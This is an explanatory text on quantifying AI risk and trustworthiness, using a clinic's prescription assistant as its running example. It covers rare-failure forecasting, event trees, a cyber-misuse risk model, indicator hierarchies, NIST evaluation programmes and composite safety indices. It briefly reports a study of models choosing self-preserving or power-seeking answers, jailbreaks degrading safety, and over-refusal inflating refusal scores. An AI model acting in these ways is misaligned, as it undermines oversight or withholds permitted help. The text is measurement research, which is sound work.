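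Littlewood and Strigini think strong prior beliefs about a system's reliability are rarely justified. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test. A good development record doesn't help much either. If a company's methods have produced ten successful products out of ten, and nobody knows anything else about them, the chance that the next one will succeed is 11 in 12, which is far too low for a product that might kill people. They found that combining a good record with a long test without failures is better than having either alone, but not dramatically better.

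Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that some doubt remains even with a lot of evidence, and a small doubt can account for most of the estimated chance of failure. Suppose a clinic is 99% sure that its assistant fails less than once in 100,000 requests, but if the clinic is wrong, the assistant might fail once in 100. The overall chance of failure on the next request could then be about 1 in 9,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

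### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

When a language model refuses a dangerous request, a pass-or-fail test doesn't show whether it had a one-in-ten chance of complying or a one-in-a-million chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measure this chance for each query and call it the elicitation probability. They can estimate it by running the same query many times or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

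They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Here is a simplified example with invented figures for the prescription assistant:

| Number of requests | Failure chance that about one of them will reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 50 | Forecast |

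The measured chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. When the number of requests grew tenfold, the size of the exponent fell by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The mathematics of extreme values gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

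Littlewood and Strigini complained that conventional software has no equivalent of the strain on a bridge, which engineers can measure long before the bridge collapses. Elicitation probabilities provide something similar for AI systems, because they can rise noticeably before anyone sees a failure.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions for making the substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

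A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, although the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was always below 0.02. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they might persuade a developer to release an unsafe system.

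Jones and colleagues also tested whether instructions for ordinary jobs, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, might lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 for questions where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, which are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

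A clinic should also consider the total risk, because small chances add up. If it makes 60,000 requests a year and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error that year is about 45%.

The method still assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model. The trend can't account for a type of query, such as a handwritten letter, that nobody included in the test. They also did not check forecasts for real deployments, which can involve billions of queries, because creating that many for comparison would have cost too much.

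### Building up a risk from its steps

People can also break an accident into steps that happen often enough to measure. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safeguard works. One path through a tree for the prescription assistant might be:

1. The assistant picks the wrong drug (1 request in 1,000).
2. The automatic safety check misses it (1 time in 10).
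3. The pharmacist misses it too (1 time in 20).
4. The patient takes the drug and comes to serious harm (1 time in 5).

Multiplying these probabilities gives one serious injury in a million requests, or about one every 17 years at this clinic. Confirming that rate directly would take three million requests without a serious injury, but a few thousand trials might be enough to estimate the probability of each of the first three steps.

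The multiplication is only right if each probability accounts for the previous steps. The assistant, the safety check and the pharmacist could all confuse two drugs with nearly identical names. If the pharmacist misses half of the errors that get past the check, instead of 1 in 20, injuries become ten times as frequent. Engineers found the same problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments showed some improvement, but much less than independent failures would have given, partly because an input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the others.

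A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram in which each node is an event or quantity, and arrows show which nodes affect the probabilities of others. The clinic could draw arrows from "similar drug names" to all three points where a mistake could occur, but it would still need the probabilities. Where there are no data, analysts can ask experts to estimate them, using a structured procedure to reduce the influence of overconfidence and of whoever speaks first.

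### A risk model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied all of these methods to AI. The team, led by the organisation SaferAI, wanted to estimate how much more damage cybercriminals would do with AI than without it. They worked in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, from an amateur sending fraudulent invoices to a state stealing secrets.
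2. They described each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
3. They estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. They chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to represent how capable an AI system is at hacking.
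5. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve particular benchmark tasks.
6. They combined the answers in a Bayesian network and drew many random samples from it to get a range of annual losses.

Their most detailed scenario concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through a vulnerable web application, steal and encrypt data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, their estimates were:

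| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Given for separate stages only |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The damage per attack is about $0.8 million, so the annual loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

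To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with an assumed 700 criminal affiliates, then estimated how many were groups of the right size, attacked companies of this kind, used both theft and encryption, and got in through a software vulnerability. For the number of attempts, three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400, and they settled on 200 because they gave most weight to how much work a gang could manage.

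To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. In a version of the Delphi method, the experts then discussed their differences in an online workshop and answered again. One scenario required 50 estimates from each person, so for the other eight scenarios the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. A human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

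With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more from AI.

The team compared the human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, they were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the model's. The human estimates also had a long upper tail, so a few very bad possibilities accounted for much of the expected loss. Human experts also made odd judgements, such as one who gave a figure three times lower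 than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to *reduce* the risk. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found another cause. The model's ranges were often much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and this affects the mean, which they calculate as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline ran from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, its mean would be 23.5. A range from 5 to 15 with the same most likely value has a mean of 10. The expected loss would fall by more than half even though the most likely value had not changed.

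The model leaves out improvements in defence and assumes attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system. The benchmarks also fit some factors badly. For example, Murray and colleagues linked ransom size to Cybench, while acknowledging that the two are probably not closely related.

### False precision

A critic could object that a figure like $102 million looks precise but is a product of guesses. If the team had chosen 350 attempts per gang instead of 200, the figure would have been $179 million. With the chance of success unchanged, the annual loss would be about $1.7 million if every range in the table were at its low end and about $2.4 billion if every range were at its high end. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction. But readers tend to remember a single number and forget its range, and a company might cite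 a low number to justify releasing a dangerous system. The estimate also excludes any kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

Supporters of numerical estimates usually reply that people who avoid numbers make the same guesses without showing them. A company that calls the risk of ransomware "moderate" must have some idea of how many gangs there are and how often they succeed, or it has no basis for the word. Two managers can also agree that a disaster is "unlikely" when one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed numbers lets experts find where they disagree. Someone who thinks there are 30 gangs can change one row of the table and see the estimated loss triple.

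Explicit numbers, unlike a rating such as "moderate", also let researchers check a model against facts its builders did not use. Murray and colleagues calculated that if every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in their scenario, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. An outside estimate for 2024 was $813 million. This check is rough, and it covers ransoms without AI.

The reply justifies writing the guesses down, but not basing a decision on the total. Murray and colleagues largely accept this, advising against using their exact figures for decisions but suggesting that the results may help set priorities. Even setting priorities this way requires care, because the apparent fall in espionage risk came partly from the shape of the language model's ranges, and a defender who took it literally might have cut the wrong budget.

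A clinic is in a better position because it can replace some of its guesses with measurements. If its event tree depends heavily on the pharmacist catching 19 errors in 20, it could add 200 wrong renewals to the pharmacist's ordinary work and count how many the pharmacist missed, with someone ready to stop those before they reached a patient.

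## From a characteristic to observable indicators

Trustworthiness cannot be counted directly, so several methods split such a quality into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, until a person can look each one up in a record or observe it. By contrast, a clinic can count the wrong prescription renewals its pharmacist misses, because it has already decided what a wrong renewal is and who should catch it.

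### Goals, questions and metrics

The best-known method is Goal-Question-Metric, which Victor Basili and David Weiss developed around 1980 while studying software errors at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. An organisation first writes down a goal that specifies what it is studying, which quality it cares about and from whose point of view. It then lists questions whose answers would show whether it has reached the goal, and chooses only metrics that help answer those questions.

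Suppose the clinic's goal is to find out, from the patients' point of view, how safely the prescription assistant handles medicines that a hospital has stopped.

| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| How often does the assistant renew a stopped medicine? | Share of requests for stopped medicines that it renews |
| How soon does it learn that a medicine has stopped? | Hours from the hospital's decision to the entry in the clinic's record |
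| Are some patients at greater risk? | The first metric, calculated separately for patients who write in a second language |

Basili wanted to discourage people from collecting whatever data was easiest to get and then looking for a use for it. The assistant's software probably logs the length of every conversation, but the clinic has no reason to report that here because it doesn't help answer any of the questions. SQuaRE's chain of definitions starts with a property already chosen, whereas Goal-Question-Metric also requires a reason for choosing it.

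The method has no rule for when the list of questions is complete. The clinic could also have asked whether patients actually took the stopped medicines, and even perfect answers to the first three questions would not show that this fourth one was missing.

### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The AI Ethics Impact Group, a German-led group of researchers, published a similar scheme in 2020 with four levels. A value is a general concern, such as transparency. A criterion defines what fulfils or violates the value, an indicator is a sign of whether a system meets the criterion, and an observable is something an assessor can check. VDE, Germany's association of electrical engineers, turned the scheme into a specification called VDE SPEC 90012. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) applies the scheme to five values: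 transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each indicator is a question with answers graded from A to G, a scale VDE (2022) modelled on the energy labels for household appliances.

One branch starts from the value "reliability" and goes down to the criterion "robustness and reliability in operation". One of the two indicators under that criterion asks whether the way people manage the AI system over its life is robust to changes in the situations it meets. The observables are:

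| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | Continuous monitoring and testing, with integrity checks, for the full range of situations |
| B | The same, for the most important situations only |
| C | Regular monitoring and testing, with integrity checks, for the most important situations |
| D | Occasional monitoring and testing, with integrity checks |
| E | Occasional monitoring and testing |
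| F | Occasional testing |
| G | None of these |

An assessor could probably settle this grade by reading the developer's procedures and a few months of records. But all seven answers describe what the developer does, not how well the assistant works. An assistant that renewed stopped medicines every week could still get an A if its developer monitored it continuously. Patients care about the assistant's errors, and monitoring is relevant evidence because a developer that looks for errors is more likely to fix them.

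The indicator for risk has the same weakness. A product gets the top grade if its risks are transparent, well documented and available to customers, however large they are. Hauschke and Hildebrandt state in their specification that the description is independent of the risk a product poses and sets no minimum requirements.

To grade a criterion, assessors convert its indicators' letter grades into numbers from 0 to 6, average them and round. They grade a value from its criteria in the same way. Exceptions apply to especially important indicators, some of which can fail a whole criterion on their own. Reliability has two equally weighted criteria, one with eight indicators and one with two, so each indicator in the smaller group usually has about four times the influence of one in the larger.

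In a passage that Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote, the AI Ethics Impact Group calls for "new deliberations at all levels" because each step involves value judgements. The group did not think anyone could deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. Two authors and 17 listed experts, mostly from companies and universities, deliberated on VDE's version, and VDE did not publish a draft first. Patients who would have chosen different indicators can at least see which ones the authors and experts chose.

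### TEVV-Athlon

VDE chose its indicators in advance for every kind of product. NIST has taken the opposite approach in a draft it released in August 2026, which leaves the choice to each organisation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes its name from "test, evaluation, verification and validation", and was open for comment until 6 October. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. For the prescription assistant, they might go like this:

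1. **Articulate and organize.** The clinic writes down what it needs to know, such as whether it can let the assistant renew blood-pressure drugs without a doctor.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and designs the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the data.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the decision, including what the tests left out.

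The second stage uses Blocks, Events and Tools. Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure, and NIST describes using Events and Tools to test a system and produce data on the Blocks. For the clinic, one Block might be the handling of stopped medicines. An Event might be a day on which staff send the assistant 200 invented requests, and a Tool might be a program that compares the assistant's renewals with the patients' records. The same Event could produce data on a second Block, such as privacy, if some of the invented patients asked about their neighbours.

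This flexibility makes the results more useful to the clinic but less useful for comparing products, because two developers could both complete a TEVV-Athlon and have no measurements in common. Marks, who advises companies on risk, warns against turning the framework into another checklist and suggests asking what an evaluation proved instead of whether the AI passed.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST had already tried a branching measure on working applications in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip.

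These tasks stand in for more serious ones. In the instructions to testers, which NIST (2025) reproduces, spoilers represent private or dangerous information, meals represent the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and travel represents confident false statements. The substitution makes the tests safe to run, but it is also the most debatable step in the exercise. A chatbot that never reveals how a series ends may still reveal a medical record, and the pilot did not test whether chatbots that withhold spoilers also protect private information.

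The testing had three parts. In model testing, typically a single engineer ran a script of fixed prompts. In red teaming, 51 people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, 19 people used the applications as an ordinary customer might. The red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators answered questions about the dialogues.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers in a "measurement tree" to produce the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The tree summarises the answers to each question, then the annotators' and testers' views, then each of the three kinds of testing. The top score is the highest of those three results. The pilot index covers only validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether an application did what its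 users needed.

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Index | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Greenberg and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank the applications. The applications did different tasks, and the scores have no margins of error. The tree is more useful for finding out why a score is high. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, which used a script of eight prompts, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". People who used the planner for real meals were much happier with it. Averaging the three kinds of testing at the top of the tree would give a score of 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, that the application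 may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not reflect how people plan meals. The clinic would want to know which explanation is right before acting on such a result.

Some results in the lower branches are also odd. In NIST's results, the television guide scored a perfect 0 for spoilers from field testers but 3.26 for broken rules from annotators. A tester who has not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, and annotators also counted withholding harmless information as a violation. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information in field testing. It seems unlikely that three applications on three subjects padded their answers almost equally. The question or the scoring may have produced the similarity, in which case this indicator contains little information about the applications.

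NIST chose which answers were relevant to validity and reliability only after testing had finished. In future, it plans to choose them while designing the questions. It also asked field testers whether they trusted the application, but left those answers out of the index. That is reasonable for an index of validity and reliability, though a team measuring trustworthiness might have put those answers at the top of its index.

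### One branch for the prescription assistant

The clinic could take six steps to get from "trustworthy" to a number in its logs. A sensible person might prefer an alternative to any row of this table.

| Step | The clinic's choice | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "trustworthy" | The assistant can meet people's expectations, and someone can check | Patients have justified confidence in it |
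| Whose expectations | Patients' | The responsible doctor's |
| Criterion | It does not renew medicines that a hospital has stopped | It does not reveal records to the wrong person |
| Indicator | How often it renews a stopped medicine | How often it warns the doctor about one |
| When a medicine counts as stopped | Once the notice is in the clinic's record | From the moment the hospital decides |
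| Logged quantity | Such renewals ÷ all renewals that month | Such renewals ÷ all requests for stopped medicines |

The last two choices have a large effect on the result. Suppose the assistant issues 4,000 renewals in a month. It receives 40 requests for medicines with a stop notice already in the record, and renews six of them. It also receives ten requests for medicines that a hospital has stopped but whose stop notice has not arrived, and renews all ten.

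| | Divided by all renewals | Divided by requests for stopped medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the clinic's record | 6 ÷ 4,000 = 0.15% | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% |
| Hospital has decided | 16 ÷ 4,000 = 0.4% | 16 ÷ 50 = 32% |

All four figures are correct. Almost anyone would be reassured to learn that only 0.15% of renewals go wrong in this way. But the rate is 32% when a patient asks for a stopped medicine, and a clinic that knew this would probably switch the assistant off until someone fixed the problem.

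The logged quantity can also miss the failure it is supposed to detect. If hospital letters arrive as scanned images that the assistant can't read, and nobody types them in, the record contains no stop notices and the clinic's chosen measure is 0%, the best possible score.

### What practitioners measure

The ten patients whose notices had not arrived also show that test results depend on which part of a system people test. The language model made no mistake in those cases, because its input did not show that the medicine had stopped. A developer that tested the model on complete records would find only the first six errors, and even a perfect model would not prevent the other ten. Testing the model alone could also make the system look worse than it is, because a software check might catch many of the model's errors before they reached anyone.

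Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023), in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, asked people who build machine learning systems how they define and measure qualities. They interviewed ten practitioners between December 2020 and February 2021, then ran a survey that 42 people answered at least in part, and could use up to 30 of the responses. Most practitioners defined qualities for the whole system and several also did so for the model, but few had considered the data. The interviewees preferred to measure the model, so their measurements covered only one part of the system they had set requirements for. The survey respondents, however, said they measured the whole system.

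The small samples make it hard to know which answer is more typical. Half of the survey respondents and six of the ten interviewees were in Sweden, and 14 of the 30 respondents were researchers. People may also find it easier to endorse whole-system measurement in a survey than to describe how they do it. Habibullah and colleagues note that several participants struggled to say how they capture measurements.

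Practitioners named several obstacles: a lack of knowledge or established practice, missing baselines, the complexity of the surrounding systems, poor data, the cost of testing, bias in the results and heavy dependence on the field of use. They found accuracy fairly easy to measure, but fairness and explainability hard. Several of these obstacles, such as missing baselines, would remain even if the clinic drew a perfect tree.

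In a newer study that covers only industry, *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from 15 companies in five countries and checked their findings in a survey of 50 others. They started from lists of more than 30 qualities, including ISO/IEC's for AI, and reduced them to nine that apply to models: correctness, robustness, efficiency, fairness, explainability, privacy, scalability, deployability and maintainability. They treat safety and security as part of robustness, so neither is listed separately. But an assistant can be robust to strange inputs and still be unsafe because of how a clinic uses it.

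Eleven of the 15 interviewees rated correctness as critically important, while ten rated fairness as unimportant or only slightly important. Ratings depended heavily on the interviewee's job. One interviewee who works on financial fraud gave fairness the top rating because the company could face legal action if women got lower credit scores than men with similar histories. So a team that let its own engineers choose the branches of a tree might leave fairness out unless the law required it.

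Wang and colleagues also found that some teams had given up on measuring data drift, a change over time in the kind of data a system receives. Drift can make a model less accurate, so companies would like to detect it and retrain, but one practitioner explained that the metrics sometimes miss a change and at other times signal one that doesn't affect the model. Several teams instead retrain on a fixed schedule or once they have enough new data. One of them retrains its detector of fake documents whenever it has found 50 good new examples. Continuous monitoring earns an A under VDE's specification, but these teams' experience suggests that the grade should depend on whether the monitoring works.

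### Whether the parts add up

Breaking a quality down helps people locate a disagreement, as Wallach and colleagues' four levels do. If a developer and a patients' group disagree about when a medicine counts as stopped, they can calculate the rate both ways and see how much it changes. The clinic can also discover before it signs a contract that it has no data for a branch.

But good results on every branch of the tree don't show that the system has the quality at the top. Suppose the clinic's indicators include the share of doubtful requests that the assistant refers to a doctor, and how quickly the doctor answers them. The assistant refers 99% of these requests, and the doctor usually answers within an hour. But the assistant also refers so many harmless requests that the doctor has started approving everything after a glance. The danger comes from how the assistant's referrals affect the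 doctor's reviews, which neither indicator measures. NIST's *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, describes a general form of this problem. Engineers often evaluate complex technology piece by piece, but the parts of an AI system influence one another and the people around them in ways that make this difficult.

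Two competent teams could also build different trees. A team of pharmacists might measure wrong drugs, wrong doses and missed interactions, while a patients' group might measure delays, refusals and whether anyone explains them. If an update halved the number of wrong renewals but doubled the number of requests that took more than a day, the pharmacists' tree would show an improvement and the patients' tree a decline. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that how a team structures a tree and summarises its branches may affect the outcome.

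A clinic could find out how much this matters by asking two teams to build trees separately and applying both to the same month of logs. If the same version of the assistant scored better on both trees, the clinic could worry less about which team was right. If not, it could trace the difference to particular branches. Some differences would come from mistakes, such as a denominator that hides the patients at risk. Others would come from the teams' goals, and more data would not resolve those. Even if both trees ranked the versions the same way, the clinic would still need other evidence of construct validity, for instance that its indicators predict which patients later come to harm.

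An evaluator can also stop dividing a characteristic into smaller parts. NIST points out that some objectives are too hard to turn into testable criteria, and that an evaluator can divide user satisfaction into detailed metrics or leave it abstract and assess it as a whole. The clinic could give an experienced pharmacist 100 complete cases a month, from the patient's first message to the handover of the medicine, and ask whether each was handled well. Different pharmacists would disagree about some cases, and a sample of 100 would rarely include an error that occurs once in a thousand cases. But a pharmacist who read the doctor's replies might well notice that they were all the same.

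## Combined scores and scores used as targets

A clinic that has measured a dozen indicators on several prescription assistants, and must choose one, can compare them using a composite score, which combines each product's indicators into a single number. Several organisations now publish such scores for AI. But the choice of formula can determine which product scores highest, and developers who know the formula can sometimes raise their scores without improving their products.

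### Building a composite

Economists have long used composite scores to compare countries on qualities such as competitiveness. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building one. Developers define the concept, choose indicators, fill in missing data and study how the indicators relate to one another. They put the indicators on a common scale (normalisation), then decide how much each one counts (weighting) and how to combine them (aggregation). Finally, they test how far the result depends on these choices, identify which indicators affect it most, compare it with other measures and decide how to present it.

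Normalisation is necessary because a clinic can't add an error rate to a waiting time in hours. A common method, min-max, gives the worst product 0 and the best 1, and places the others in proportion between them. Other methods use ranks or the distance from a target.

The handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Most composites weight all indicators equally, which is also a judgement. If a clinic's composite had six indicators of privacy and two of correct doses, equal weights would make privacy count three times as much as doses. Some builders give experts a fixed number of points to divide among the indicators, which works for up to about a dozen indicators. Others derive weights from correlations, but a correlation doesn't show how much an indicator matters.

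### How the formula picks the winner

Suppose two assistants have these scores, already on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Robustness | Privacy | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.699 | 0.40 |
| System B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.70 |

A has the higher arithmetic mean (the ordinary average). With this mean, a gain of 0.01 in robustness offsets a loss of 0.01 in safety, however unsafe the assistant already is.

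The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores, ranks B first. A gain on one score can still offset a loss on another, but the gain needed depends on the scores. Because A scores 0.40 on safety and 0.95 on robustness, it would need about 0.024 more robustness to offset a loss of 0.01 in safety (0.95 ÷ 0.40 × 0.01). A's developer would therefore gain most by working on safety, and the handbook counts this incentive to fix low scores as an advantage of the geometric mean.

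With the minimum, a high score on one quality cannot make up for a low score on another, and B easily beats A. But the minimum depends only on the worst score. An assistant that scored 0.41 on all three qualities would beat A, though it would be barely safer and much worse on the other two qualities.

A sensitivity test shows that A's lead is fragile. Equal weights give safety 33% of the total. If the clinic keeps the arithmetic mean but raises safety's weight above about 36%, splitting the rest equally, B overtakes A, and a choice of 33% over 37% would be hard to justify.

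Normalisation can also reverse the result. With only these two products, min-max scaling gives A scores of 1, 1 and 0, and B scores of 0, 0 and 1, so A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. If a third developer offers a poor product that scores 0.15, 0.10 and 0.40, its low scores widen the ranges for robustness and privacy, and B's normalised scores on those measures rise from 0 to 0.75. B then leads by 0.83 to 0.67, although neither A nor B has changed.

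A clinic could avoid some of this by setting a minimum for each quality and averaging only the products that pass. Raza and colleagues similarly report a separate band, from 0 to 4, for each of their eight dimensions, and allow a weighted total only if evaluators declare and justify the weights before scoring. Certain results override the normal bands. For example, an agent gets 0 for safety if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, whatever else it does well. That limit is very lenient for a clinic. The framework's default thresholds for error rates put anything below 5% in the top band, so if they applied to unsafe actions, an assistant that took 2,900 unsafe actions in 60,000 requests could count as "excellent".

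### Four published indices

AILuminate is a chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its test prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical advice. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, specialised AI models judge which replies break the rules. The grade depends on how the share of violations compares with a reference made from two small models that anyone can download. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, and "Very Good" means fewer than half. The top grade, "Excellent", requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of replies, and none of the 15 systems from 2024 in the published English results earned it.

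Most of the grades are relative to a reference, so a system's grade can change when the system does not. An assistant that breaks the rules in 0.9% of replies gets "Very Good" if the reference breaks them in 2%. Once better small models bring the reference down to 1%, the same assistant gets "Good". MLCommons acknowledges that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. The benchmark also covers only single exchanges, and its rule on medical advice concerns statements without a disclaimer, so a prescription assistant that recommended the wrong dose and added a disclaimer might well pass.

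A good grade also applies only to ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests of several leading models graded "Good" or "Very Good". When testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, safety fell in every model tested.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched another index on 1 December 2026. It uses five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreaks are used. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would rank first. Refusals get more weight because the harms are serious, and the size of that weight can change which model ranks higher. For example, if a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers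 80% of harmless ones, while a more helpful model refuses 90% and answers 98%, the cautious model would score higher with 70% of the weight on refusals (93.3 to 92.4), but the helpful model would score higher with equal weights (94 to 89.5).

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right response to them depends on judgement or context. This makes the score easier to defend, but a clinic could learn very little from it about renewing stopped medicines. The omissions may also affect how developers behave. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A developer that trained a model for this index could make the model worse at handling private data without lowering its score.

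The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of products. For the summer edition, seven outside experts considered evidence on 37 indicators and gave each of nine companies a grade in six domains. These are the results for the top three:

| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
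| Current harms (9) | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic has the best overall grade, but it gets only a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for extreme risks from future AI. If each company's overall grade were its lowest category grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie. A reader who thinks existential safety matters more than everything else combined should look at that category's grade and ignore the overall one.

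Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out the weights. If the six domains count equally, each indicator of existential safety counts 2.5 times as much as each indicator of information sharing. Some of the indicators are also debatable as measures of safety. One tracks whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A very careful company could still disagree with that policy.

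Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public information and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey. These four companies also have the lowest scores. They may have the worst practices, or they may have practices similar to other companies' but publish less about them. The index can't easily distinguish these explanations, though a company that wants public trust has good reason to publish more.

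The index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which draws on European law, shows how an average can hide a failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro has scores of 49, 93 and 68, which average 70 and earn it a B, or "Good", even though anything below 50 is "Poor" on the same scale. The geometric mean would be about 68, still a B. Only a minimum for each dimension would have made the grade reflect the low score.

### The case for a single number

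Supporters of composites can point out that the clinic will buy only one assistant, and a formula at least shows how it weighed some qualities against others. A single number is also easier for the public to follow than 37. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create "reputational pressure" on companies whose competitors might otherwise gain by cutting corners.

It's hard to tell how much the index influences companies. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the summer edition, but the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if they approached certain dangers. The companies might have retreated further without the index, or it might have made no difference.

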